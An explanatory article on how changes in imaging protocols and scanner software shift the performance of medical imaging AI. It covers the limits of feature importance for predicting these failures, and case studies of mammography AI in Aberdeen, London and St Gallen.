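# How changes in imaging protocol affect medical AI, and whether feature importance can predict the failures

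## How scans are made and what feature importance measures

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses a scan and produces a result, such as the probability that a mammogram shows cancer or the outline of a brain lesion. Most of these systems are deep neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on thousands of scans with known answers, adjusting the numbers until the outputs match. The network learns what disease looks like on the machines that made those scans.

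Hospitals replace their imaging machines, install software updates, reprogram MRI examinations and lower the dose of CT scans. The machine, software and settings together form the acquisition protocol. When the protocol changes, images of the same patient look different, and an AI model that reads them may make mistakes, often without warning. In Aberdeen, a software update to the mammography machines tripled an AI system's recall rate, the share of screened people called back for further examination.

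One proposal for predicting such failures is to use feature importance, meaning any measure of how much a model's output or accuracy depends on a given input. If a model relies on fine texture and the new software smooths that texture away, a hospital should expect the model to perform worse. Whether this reasoning works in practice depends on how a protocol affects an image and what an importance score measures.

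### What a protocol fixes

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the body, and a detector on the far side records what comes out. The protocol sets the tube voltage (in kilovolts peak, kVp), which controls how energetic the beam is, and the product of current and exposure time (in milliampere-seconds, mAs), which controls the amount of radiation. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography*, radiographers took frontal chest images of one patient group at 105–110 kVp and 8–12 mAs, with the detector 150 cm from the source. Mammography involves more variables. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) lists the tube's anode and filter, the type of detector, the grid that catches scattered rays, and the dose, which can differ between countries even for the same model of machine. The anode, filter and voltage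 affect the contrast between tissues, and the detector affects sharpness and noise.

Software then processes the image. Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic image quality evaluation in digital radiography using for‐processing and for‐presentation images*, tested a unit that produces two images from each exposure, a raw one for processing and a clinical one for presentation. To make the clinical image, the software compresses the range of brightness and may sharpen edges or suppress noise. According to Goldring and colleagues, every manufacturer of mammography machines has its own proprietary processing software, often with more than one version in use at a time, and some suppliers adjust the result to suit local readers. This processing can alter features used in diagnosis. A cyst generally has a sharp edge and a tumour a fuzzy or spiky one, and sharpening or blurring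 can make the two look more alike. A mammography model can therefore receive unfamiliar images even when the hardware has not changed.

Computed tomography (CT) passes X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer works out how strongly each small block of tissue, or voxel, weakens the beam. It reports this attenuation, μ, in Hounsfield units:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ of water) / (μ of water − μ of air)

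Water therefore has a value of 0, air −1000 and fat about −100 on any properly adjusted scanner. A hospital can check its scanner with a phantom, a test object of known composition.

The scale is more consistent for some materials than for others. Van de Kleut, Buckley and Ali (2025), in *Evaluating the use of diagnostic CT with flattening filter free beams*, scanned one phantom on machines from three manufacturers, and used three voltages on one of those machines. Water read between −10 and 0 in every scan. The densest bone insert read between 1168 and 1218 across the three machines at 120 kVp, but on the machine tested at three voltages it fell from 1387 at 100 kVp to 1081 at 140 kVp. These differences hardly mattered for planning radiotherapy, the study's purpose, because they changed the calculated dose by at most 0.3%. They might matter more for a model that judges calcium by its brightness.

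CT values also shift with slice thickness and with the reconstruction kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. In *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification*, median values rose by about 7.8 units per millimetre of slice thickness because thicker slices blend neighbouring tissues. The correlation was only moderate (0.40). Kernels made a bigger difference, with two giving medians near −1045 and two others giving −998 and −990.

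Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) works on another principle. A magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei in the body, radio pulses knock them out of line, and the scanner records the signal they emit as they return. Two time constants, T1 and T2, describe the return, and they differ from tissue to tissue. An MRI sequence is a programmed pattern of pulses and timings that decides which tissues look bright or dark. In the simplest common sequence, the spin echo, the signal from a voxel is roughly

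S = k × ρ × (1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

Here ρ is the density of hydrogen, TR (repetition time) is the interval between successive excitations, and TE (echo time) is the delay before the scanner records the signal. The factor k combines the effects of the receiver coil, the amplifier and the software's scaling.

Hounsfield's formula compares every tissue with two reference substances, so constants of this kind cancel out. Ordinary MRI has no such reference, so the factor k remains and a voxel value of 400 can't be interpreted by itself. Dividing each image by its own average would remove k but not the effects of TR and TE, which differ between tissues.

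These settings vary in practice. *Intensity standardization methods in magnetic resonance imaging of head and neck cancer* (Wahid, He and colleagues, 2021) used scans of 15 patients from different institutions. All the scans were called "T2-weighted", yet each patient had a different protocol, with echo times from 71 to 124 milliseconds and slices from 2 to 6 mm thick. Suppose two tissues are alike except that T2 is 80 milliseconds in one and 160 in the other. By the formula, the second tissue is 1.6 times as bright as the first at the shortest of those echo times and 2.2 times as bright at the longest, so multiplying one image by a constant can't turn it into the other.

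*Image harmonization improves consistency of intra-rater delineations of MS lesions* describes a reproducible MRI intensity scale as practically impossible at present, and says that simple rescaling generally cannot correct the differences between scans. Wahid and colleagues had more success with rescaling. They measured how much the average brightness of healthy tissues varied between patients, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement. The variation was 0.29 in the mixed group and 0.15 in 15 other patients who all had the same machine and protocol. The best rescaling methods reduced the mixed group's figure to 0.17. But this test covers only average brightness in healthy tissue, and a model that looks for tumours needs the contrast between tissues, which the echo time has already altered. Some special scans measure T1 or T2 directly, in physical units, but routine care seldom includes them.

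This suggests that MRI models should suffer most from a change of scanner. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, used seven public datasets to train networks on one manufacturer's scans and test them on scans from other manufacturers. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). The AUC fell on average by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They attribute this order to CT's more standardised acquisition, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is thin. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset. The MRI average is heavily influenced by one prostate model, whose AUC dropped from 0.791 to 0.505, and without it the average MRI loss is 0.034. The team also normalised the intensities of all images beforehand,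 which may have reduced any advantage that Hounsfield units give CT.

### Acquisition shift and other kinds of shift

Two groups of scans from different machines usually come from different patients too, so the machines may not be the cause of a drop in accuracy between the groups. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) separates the possible causes by distinguishing the patient's true anatomy, the image of it, and the label the model should predict.

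| Kind of shift | What changes between training and use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | the image that a given anatomy produces | scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |
| Population | the anatomy of the people scanned | age, sex, diet, genetics |
| Prevalence | the share of people with the disease | balance of cases and controls |
| Manifestation | the anatomy that a given disease produces | a disease that takes another form elsewhere |
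| Annotation | the label that a given image receives | labelling policy, experience of the annotators |

Real deployments mix acquisition shift and population shift. In an example from Castro and colleagues, developers train a brain tumour model on research scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, and hospitals then use it with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The images differ in quality, which is acquisition shift, and the patients differ in age, which is population shift. To isolate acquisition shift, researchers have to keep the anatomy the same by scanning one person twice, scanning a phantom, or processing one exposure with two versions of the software. The terminology adds to the difficulty, because the literature has several names for the same concept, including "domain drift" and "distributional shift" (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024, *Bias Assessment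 and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*).

If a hospital's model begins to mark twice as many mammograms as suspicious, cancer may have become more common among the women screened, or the machine may be producing different images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that both changes can affect the distribution of a model's outputs in similar ways but need different remedies. A simple adjustment of the outputs often corrects for a change in prevalence, but the same adjustment can badly distort the model's probabilities when the images have changed (an acquisition shift).

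They also simulated acquisition shifts by varying the mix of scanners in a large American mammography dataset. With 250 examinations, comparing the model's outputs before and after detected only 25% of the shifts. Comparing image features detected at least 80%, unless an untrained network extracted the features. Stable outputs are therefore poor evidence that the images have not changed. They may still mean that the change did not harm this particular model, because it affected something in the images that the model's task did not need.

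A protocol can also harm a model by introducing a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself. If most of the sick patients in the data come from one hospital, a mark left by that hospital's machine can serve as a shortcut. Dombrowski and colleagues cite models for detecting collapsed lungs that relied on chest tubes already inserted in some patients.

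### Ranking, thresholds and probabilities

A model's output counts as positive when its score is above a decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the model marks positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it marks negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be chosen based on the harm of each kind of error. Their example is a model for ovarian tumours with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

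The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although women at extremely high risk would then be steered away from surgery. In an invented example with eight people, new image processing moves every score halfway towards 1, while the threshold stays at 0.5.

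| | Old processing | New processing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of four healthy people | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 |
| Scores of four diseased people | 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| AUC (15 of 16 pairs in the right order) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity at 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| Specificity at 0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| Diseased people expected from the scores | 4 | 6 |

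The model still ranks people as well as before, but it is now useless as a filter because it marks everybody positive. Moving the threshold to 0.75 restores the old sensitivity and specificity. This is threshold recalibration, which means choosing a new decision threshold, or rescaling the scores, for a new machine or site. Probability calibration, by contrast, is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The simplest check is whether the scores add up to the true number of diseased people, which is 4. The bottom row of the table shows that the old scores add up to 4 and the new ones to 6. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this, so a doctor who reads 0.9 as "nine in ten" is still misled. Rescaling the scores (doubling each and subtracting 1) would fix both problems.

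Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, built a breast cancer detector and set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on one manufacturer's scanner. On three other manufacturers' machines, the AUC stayed similar but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. The worst result was on a scanner in Hungary, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that 0 is no better than chance) was 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after they realigned the distribution of scores with the original one. The index barely moved on the other two machines because gains in sensitivity or specificity offset losses in the other, which shows that a single summary number can hide a change in the balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

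*High AUROC can mask decision failure in sepsis transcriptomic classifiers* reports a more extreme case from outside imaging. Its models, which read gene activity, kept an AUC of 0.999 or 1.00 on three outside groups of patients but called every sample negative at the usual threshold of 0.5. Thresholds do not explain every failure, though. An MRI model in *MRI-based preoperative WHO grade prediction in meningioma* found only 41% of high-grade brain tumours at outside hospitals, which the study attributes partly to the transferred threshold. A lower threshold, also fixed in advance on the original data, found 83%, but with a specificity of 49%.

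### Ways of measuring importance

A "feature" may be a single pixel, a whole MRI sequence, or a radiomics feature, which is a predefined numerical measure of shape, intensity or texture. Four families of methods assign importance to these inputs.

Permutation is the easiest method to carry out. An analyst shuffles one feature's values among the patients and records how far accuracy falls. Removal takes away a whole input, such as one sequence from a brain MRI examination. The analyst then either fills the gap with a blank, to test how much this model uses the input, or retrains the model without it, to test how much any model would need it.

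A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs can be added. Let v stand for the model's expected output when only the listed inputs are available. With two inputs there are two orders, and input 1 receives

½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)] + ½ [v(1) − v(none)]

For a linear model with independent features, this reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the mean, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows. The same method works when the inputs are whole MRI sequences and v measures accuracy.

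A saliency map marks the pixels that a model's output is most sensitive to, or those the output is attributed to. The basic version uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. Each map describes a single image and doesn't show whether the output was right.

A fifth approach leaves the image features alone and regresses the model's errors on the scan settings:

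log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁ × slice thickness + β₂ × tube voltage + …

The coefficients measure the importance of the protocol. A large β₁ is a reason to worry about thick slices even if nobody knows which image feature is responsible for the harm. Most of the settings are easy to obtain because each scan's file records them along with the software version, though Goldring and colleagues caution that some fields are not filled in consistently and that manufacturers put others in private tags. The method can't estimate a coefficient for a setting that never varied in the data. And if doctors order thin slices for the patients they are most worried about, β₁ mixes the effect of the slices with that of the illness.

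### Weight times displacement

A linear model shows why importance cannot settle the matter by itself. Let the output be

f = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let a new protocol shift the two features of the same patient by δ₁ and δ₂. Subtracting the old output from the new one leaves

change in f = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂

Each feature contributes its weight times its displacement to the error. Suppose that the two features are independent and vary equally among patients, with weights of 2 and 1. On the old images, the first feature's gradient is twice as large, its Shapley values are twice as large on average, and shuffling it produces four times the mean squared change in output, so all three methods rank it higher. If the new protocol moves the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 1.5, the first contributes an error of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The second contributes 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, which is 7.5 times as much, although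 it ranks lower.

When features vary by different amounts, a feature's importance on old data behaves like |w| × σ, where w is the model's weight on the feature and σ is the feature's spread among patients. If a protocol change shifts the feature by δ, the shift in units of that spread is |δ| / σ. The risk is the product of the two, |w| × |δ|, because σ cancels. Importance is therefore only one factor of the risk, and the other has to come from another source, such as paired scans, phantoms or simulation.

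*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a lemma of the same form, in which the shift that affects a model is the sum of each feature's importance times the shift in that feature. The paper concludes that a shift harms performance only through features on which the model relies. This is true if reliance means a feature's weight, but it can fail if reliance means importance measured on the old data. Suppose every training scan had the same slice thickness, and a texture feature that depends on thickness was therefore the same in everyone. Its permutation importance would be zero because shuffling identical values changes nothing, and its Shapley values would be zero because every value equals the mean. The feature could still have any weight, because the training data did not constrain it, and a nonzero weight would change the model's output once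 scans had thicker slices.

The lemma also sums magnitudes, but actual displacements have signs. If the second weight had been −1, the total change would have been 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3 instead of 1.7. With other numbers, the two terms could cancel, and the model would look robust until a different protocol changed only one of them.

The effect on accuracy depends on whether every patient's score changes by the same amount. If all scores rise by 1.7, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, and raising the threshold by 1.7 restores the original classifications. If the new processing changes scores more for dense breasts than for fatty ones, for example, the ranking changes. The AUC can then fall, and no single threshold will restore the original ranking.

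Once a hospital has images from the new protocol, it can compute the contributions directly. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) redefines v as the prediction when only a chosen set of features has shifted, and computes Shapley values from it. In the example above, these values are exactly 0.2 and 1.5. Hospitals seldom scan the same patient under both protocols, so the method matches the old and new distributions to estimate what each new case would have looked like before the shift. The method can therefore explain a failure that has begun, but a hospital that wants to forecast one must first obtain the displacement.

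Deep networks are not linear, so the sum is no longer exact. One reason is that features interact. If a model's output is x₁ × x₂, raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.3 for a patient whose x₂ is 3 and nothing for a patient whose x₂ is 0, so no single weight describes the effect of x₁. Networks also contain units that stay at zero until their input passes some level. Suppose a feature acts only through a unit with a level of 3, and the feature never exceeded 2 in the old scans. Gradient, permutation and Shapley value then all give it no importance, yet a displacement of 1.5 takes a patient from 2 to 3.5 and switches the unit on. The gradient from the old scans is therefore reliable only for small displacements.

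Correlated features can also hide differences in how models will respond to a new protocol. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the training scans, the models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ would give identical outputs on those scans, so their old accuracy figures would be the same. If a new protocol then shifted x₂ alone by 1.5, their outputs would change by 0, 3 and 1.5, respectively.

Shapley values can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* uses a version that replaces a missing input with the value expected from the inputs that are present. A feature with a weight of zero then gets credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses. This property is useful when a new protocol changes the correlation between two features, because the Shapley values change even if each feature's own distribution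 stays the same and tests of one feature at a time detect nothing.

Attempts to explain a failure after it happens have the same problem. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides a gap in accuracy between two sites among the variables that differ. It warns that some methods can give high importance to a hypothetical shift that contradicts the true causes. Changing one feature while holding related features fixed may describe a scan that no machine would produce.

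The importance of individual pixels is hard to interpret because there are so many of them, and a software update that brightens an image shifts them all together. Suppose a model gives each of a million pixels a weight of 0.0001, and the update brightens each pixel by 0.01. Each pixel then adds only one millionth to the output, but together they add 1, enough to move a score from one end of the scale to the other. The model's saliency map would be a uniform grey because every pixel has the same weight.

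## Aberdeen: a mammography software update triples an AI's recall rate

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read the images, and a third decides if they disagree. AI could take over part of this work, but a review for the UK National Screening Committee found the evidence insufficient, partly because it was unclear how well a preset decision threshold performs. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested one such threshold on past mammograms from NHS Grampian, the service that covers Aberdeen and north-east Scotland. Because the mammograms were from past screening, the AI's output did not affect which women were called back.

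The AI was Mia 2.0.1, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies. It uses several deep networks to score each examination from 0 to 1, based on the four standard images (two of each breast). Kheiron had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's. All five machines in Aberdeen were Hologic Selenia Dimensions models, and the researchers knew of no differences between them. Mia had been calibrated on an older Hologic model but never evaluated on this one. Kheiron ran the software without knowing who had cancer, and academic data scientists compared the scores with the diagnoses on a secure system the company could not access.

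### The preset threshold

The main dataset had 55,916 examinations from April 2016 to March 2019, including 450 in which screening had found a cancer. Mia's AUC was 0.95, which is very good. At its preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service recalled. It would have caught 438 of the 450 cancers, but with 61 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about six in the actual service.

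This comparison is slightly biased against Mia because the 450 cancers are those that the human readers found. The service therefore scores 100% by definition, and any cancer that only Mia flagged counts as a false alarm. But such cancers are far too rare to explain a recall rate of nearly half.

The team then gave Kheiron a sample of 16,204 examinations with their outcomes so that the company could calculate a local threshold. Kheiron's rule was to choose the threshold p that minimises

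|sensitivity(p) − specificity(p)|

or, in other words, to make the two equal. The answer was 0.2938. This rule ignores how rare cancer is. If sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, then among 1,000 women, of whom about eight have cancer, Mia would miss roughly one cancer and flag 99 healthy women. The recall rate would be nearly 11%, twice the service's own, on a machine that suited Mia perfectly. A threshold based on the harm of each kind of error, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend, would probably have been higher.

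### Four machines, four dates

With the threshold at 0.2938, the recall rate jumped on four of the five units, on a different date for each. The researchers looked in the image headers, the records of scan settings stored with each image, and found that the jumps coincided with an update of the units' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. By their estimate, unit 4 received the update in September 2016 and units 1, 2 and 3 received it in February, March and May 2019. The fifth, a mobile unit, kept version 1.7 throughout. (The team had images up to March 2020, so it could also see the jump that came after the main study period.)

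| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Mia's lowest and highest monthly recall rates are both 2.9 times as high after the update. Some months include few women (the 38.6% is 86 out of 223), but the lowest rate on the new software is well above the highest on the old.

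These circumstances come close to a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control give some units a treatment and leave others without it. An older group of women or more cancer in the region is an unlikely cause, because either would have had to reach unit 4 in 2016, spare the other units for more than two years, and then reach each of them around the time of its update. More cancer should also have raised the first reader's recall rate, which hardly moved. The same version of Mia scored every image, so a change in the AI can't explain the rise either.

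This is not quite an experiment, because the order of the updates was not random, different women came before and after, and the dates are estimates. An engineer installing new software might also adjust something else on the same visit, and a header that gives the version number might not record it. These limitations seem unlikely to produce four separate jumps in the same direction, but "the update" could be a package of changes.

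The update also doesn't explain all of the 47.7%. In the counts for the first reader, 45,660 of the 55,916 examinations took place on version 1.7 and 10,256 on version 1.8. Even if the preset threshold had flagged every woman in the second group, it would still have flagged 16,415 in the first, or 36%. The preset threshold was therefore much too low for these machines before the update, which added a second error. A hospital that had corrected the first error in 2016 and then stopped checking would still have been affected by the second after the update.

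### A threshold for each version

Kheiron now calculated two thresholds, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. An examination that scored 0.35 would be positive on version 1.7 and negative on version 1.8.

The second threshold was harder to set because few women with cancer had been scanned on version 1.8. The team supplied 35 more cancer cases from unit 4, which brought the total to 97. It also relaxed its definition of a healthy woman, because the definition used for the first local threshold required a clear mammogram three years later, and too few women scanned on the new software had one yet. At Aberdeen's rates, finding 97 cancers takes about 12,000 examinations, or eight months of screening by the whole service even if every unit had switched on the same day. Recalibrating this way is slow, which is one reason to consider aligning the scores automatically, without diagnoses.

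The researchers tested the new thresholds on 45,444 examinations, with 303 cancers, that Kheiron had not used to set them.

| | Preset threshold | One threshold per version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged, out of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Recalls per cancer flagged | 74 | 21 | 9 |

With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 16,033 fewer women but detected 21 fewer cancers. It still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader did, and the 16 more cancers it detected than the first reader could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Its recall rate was also above the 9% that the UK accepts from a pair of readers with arbitration. De Vries and colleagues conclude that Mia would be best used together with human readers, as Kheiron also recommends.

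Mia flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which the service had missed and which came to light between screening rounds. Flagging 13.0% of women at random would have caught about 18 of them.

Recall rates still differed between the units, from 11.9% to 15.5%. The differences are statistically significant but small compared with the threefold increase, and the highest rate comes from the mobile unit, which had only 839 examinations.

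### What the update did to the images

De Vries and colleagues report only that version 1.8 included several enhancements that may affect image characteristics. They did not measure sharpness, contrast or noise before and after the update, and they had no exposures processed with both versions. The cause of the higher recall rate could be stronger edge enhancement, a different brightness curve or something else that human readers ignore.

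It's also unclear whether the update only raised the scores or made Mia worse at telling women with cancer from women without it. The study gives one AUC for both versions together. Unit 4 provides some evidence, since it ran version 1.8 for all but the first five months of the main study period. Because the rule for setting thresholds makes sensitivity and specificity equal, a serious loss of ranking ability should have lowered both. Unit 4's specificity was 87.3%, in line with 86.2–88.7% on units 1 to 3. Its sensitivity was lower than theirs at 83.9%, but this was based on only 31 cancers, of which Mia caught 26, and the confidence interval is 66% to 95%. These figures best fit a shift in scores that left the ranking mostly intact, though 31 cancers are too few to be sure.

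Nobody ran an importance analysis on Mia before the update, so it is unknown whether one would have predicted the jump. Saliency maps from version 1.7 images might have shown, for example, that Mia relied on the edges of lesions. Predicting the jump would also have required knowing how version 1.8 changed edges. Hologic, or a hospital that had kept its raw exposures, could in principle have measured this by processing the same exposures with both versions.

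Regressing the AI's decisions on the scan settings would have been more useful here, but only after unit 4 switched software in September 2016, because the version didn't vary before then. Anyone running Mia in the background could then have compared its recall rate on unit 4's scans before and after the switch, with the other units as controls. This would have given more than two years' warning before the next unit's update. A monthly chart of recall rates for each machine would have worked just as well.

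Such a regression can also find weaknesses in an AI that human performance conceals. *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of another set of mammograms in which the AI's specificity fell by 4.5% for each standard deviation of extra X-ray exposure, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. Firmer compression of the breast was associated with a small loss for the radiologists and no detected loss for the AI. The study doesn't explain what happened at Aberdeen, where the suspected cause is processing software, but there too the AI's performance changed while the human readers' stayed steady.

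The Aberdeen evidence comes from one product in one service. Blum, Morant and colleagues have since compared three machines in a Swiss screening programme (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026).

### GEMINI: the same service with live AI

In 2023 the Aberdeen service tried Mia on current patients in a study called GEMINI, which covered 10,889 women screened between February and October. The study used version 3 of Mia with four thresholds, each suited to a different role in the workflow. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

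The earlier experience partly shaped the preparations. The thresholds had been tuned and validated on the old Aberdeen images, but by 2023 the mammography units ran software version 1.10. Kheiron recommended recalibrating before the start, which time and governance constraints prevented. The team instead kept the existing thresholds and paused all changes to the machines' hardware and software during the study. The evaluation plan required a validation report before the launch. It also provided for exporting Mia's raw scores with the machine data from the image headers, which would be needed to trace another jump to its cause.

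At the threshold used live, Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. The increase is far smaller than the threefold jump, but at about four standard errors, it is too large to be sampling error alone. De Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or the newer machine software as possible reasons. Mia itself was also a new version, and routine screening found more cancer than before (9.7 per 1,000 women, up from 8.0). Without a recalibration on version 1.10 images, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the machines.

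In the live part of the study, two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's output. If they decided against recall but Mia had flagged the case, two or three senior readers looked again, with Mia's suspicious regions marked on the images. This happened for 1,345 women. The senior readers dismissed 1,290 of these alerts, most often because comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and recalled the other 55 women. Eleven of them had cancer. Routine reading had found cancer in 106 women, so the extra review increased the number detected by 10.4%. In GEMINI, unlike in the earlier study, some women returned for tests because of the AI, but only after senior readers had agreed with its alerts.

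On its own, this extra check raised the recall rate by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6%. The researchers therefore simulated a workflow in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever neither it nor the first reader recommended recall. Combined with the live check, this would still have found the 11 extra cancers, while lowering the recall rate by 0.8% and the number of human readings by up to 31%, or 19% if three senior readers reviewed each alert instead of one.

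Some of these gains would be smaller across the whole service. Mia's exclusion criteria ruled out 1,260 examinations, and an IT error kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it. Three-year follow-up is not yet available, so the number of cancers that both Mia and the readers missed is unknown. More importantly, the team measured the benefits while deliberately postponing updates to the mammography machines, which a screening service can't do indefinitely. De Vries and colleagues recommend considering ways to monitor the AI after each change to the imaging system, possibly including scans of realistic breast phantoms.

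## London and St Gallen: how far a new threshold can correct for a new machine

After a software update, the Aberdeen team gave each version its own threshold. This works only if the AI still scores most women with cancer above most healthy women on the new images. Two studies published in 2026 applied the same remedy to different mammography machines, one in London and the other in the Swiss canton of St Gallen.

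### London: a new threshold after two weeks

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They first ran it on past mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, with a separate threshold for each service. Of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, the AI found 54.1% and the first human reader found 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%).

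Performance was much the same on machines from Hologic, Siemens and GE, but it differed between two Hologic models. The AI would have recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. Comparing results only by manufacturer would have missed this difference. The Aberdeen machines were also Selenia Dimensions models, and an AI calibrated on an older Hologic model flagged far too many women there. The machine may not explain all of the difference in recall rates, though, because the two groups were different women and the thresholds varied between services.

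Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran a silent trial of the AI at 12 sites belonging to two London services. The AI scored 9,266 live examinations, and clinicians did not see its output. The team set the initial thresholds using the historical images and reviewed them after about two weeks. Nobody knew yet which women had cancer, so the team used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. The team wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did, and to send fewer than 2.5 times as many cases to arbitration as two human readers would.

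| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, initial threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought the AI at service 1 to the edge of the target, 2.0 points above the first reader. At service 2 it was still 5.3 points above. One likely reason is that the women screened varied markedly from week to week, so two weeks of data were an unreliable basis for a threshold.

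The AUC for single breasts was 0.98 in both the live run and the past data, which the team reanalysed with the same three-month follow-up. The scores had apparently shifted without changing the ranking. But the live run included only 73 cancers, and because nobody saw the AI's output, human readers had found all of them. This analysis counts any cancer the readers missed as a healthy case. The AUC therefore shows that the AI still ranked the cancers visible to readers very well, but it is weaker evidence about subtle ones.

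Kelly and colleagues name three possible causes of the drift. The images used to set the thresholds were eight years older than those in the live run, and in that time the services had introduced newer machines, including the Selenia Dimensions. Human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2. The case mix also differed, with more cancer in the weeks after the adjustment than before it.

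The readers' behaviour can't change the AI's recall rate, because the AI scores the images without them, but it can widen the gap between the AI and the first reader, which the team was trying to limit. Extra cancers can't have raised the AI's recall rate much. Only 0.79% of the women had cancer, so excluding all of these women would have lowered the rate by less than a percentage point. Other differences in case mix, such as the share of women attending for the first time, could matter more.

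That leaves the machines as the most plausible main cause, and the comparison of the two Hologic models in the past data supports this. In their discussion, Kelly and colleagues go further and attribute a doubling of the recall rate to the change in machine type. The live run can't confirm this, because machines, women and readers all changed between 2016 and 2023, and each service adjusted its threshold for all its machines at once. In Aberdeen, by contrast, the units switched software on different dates. A better test would compare women screened at one service in the same weeks on old and new machines, ideally assigned at random.

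*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the work, describes the drift as a difference between historical training data and modern clinical data, whereas the paper itself refers to the data used to set the thresholds. The distinction matters because the remedy for outdated threshold data is a new threshold, but a model trained on outdated data may need replacing. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate drift, but think substantial changes in how images are made may require retraining.

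### St Gallen: one AI, three scales

The AI tested in the St Gallen programme was probably trained on few, if any, images from the programme's Philips machine. Blum and colleagues ran ProFound AI 3.1, a commercial product from iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms taken at six sites in 2022 and 2023. The women had 130 cancers, 115 found by screening and 15 that appeared within a year. ProFound gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. Its licence covered all three machines in the programme, made by Siemens, GE and Philips, but an iCAD executive said the roughly six million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

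| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found by screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Women flagged at a common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged at 23 | 67 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 23 of 35 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
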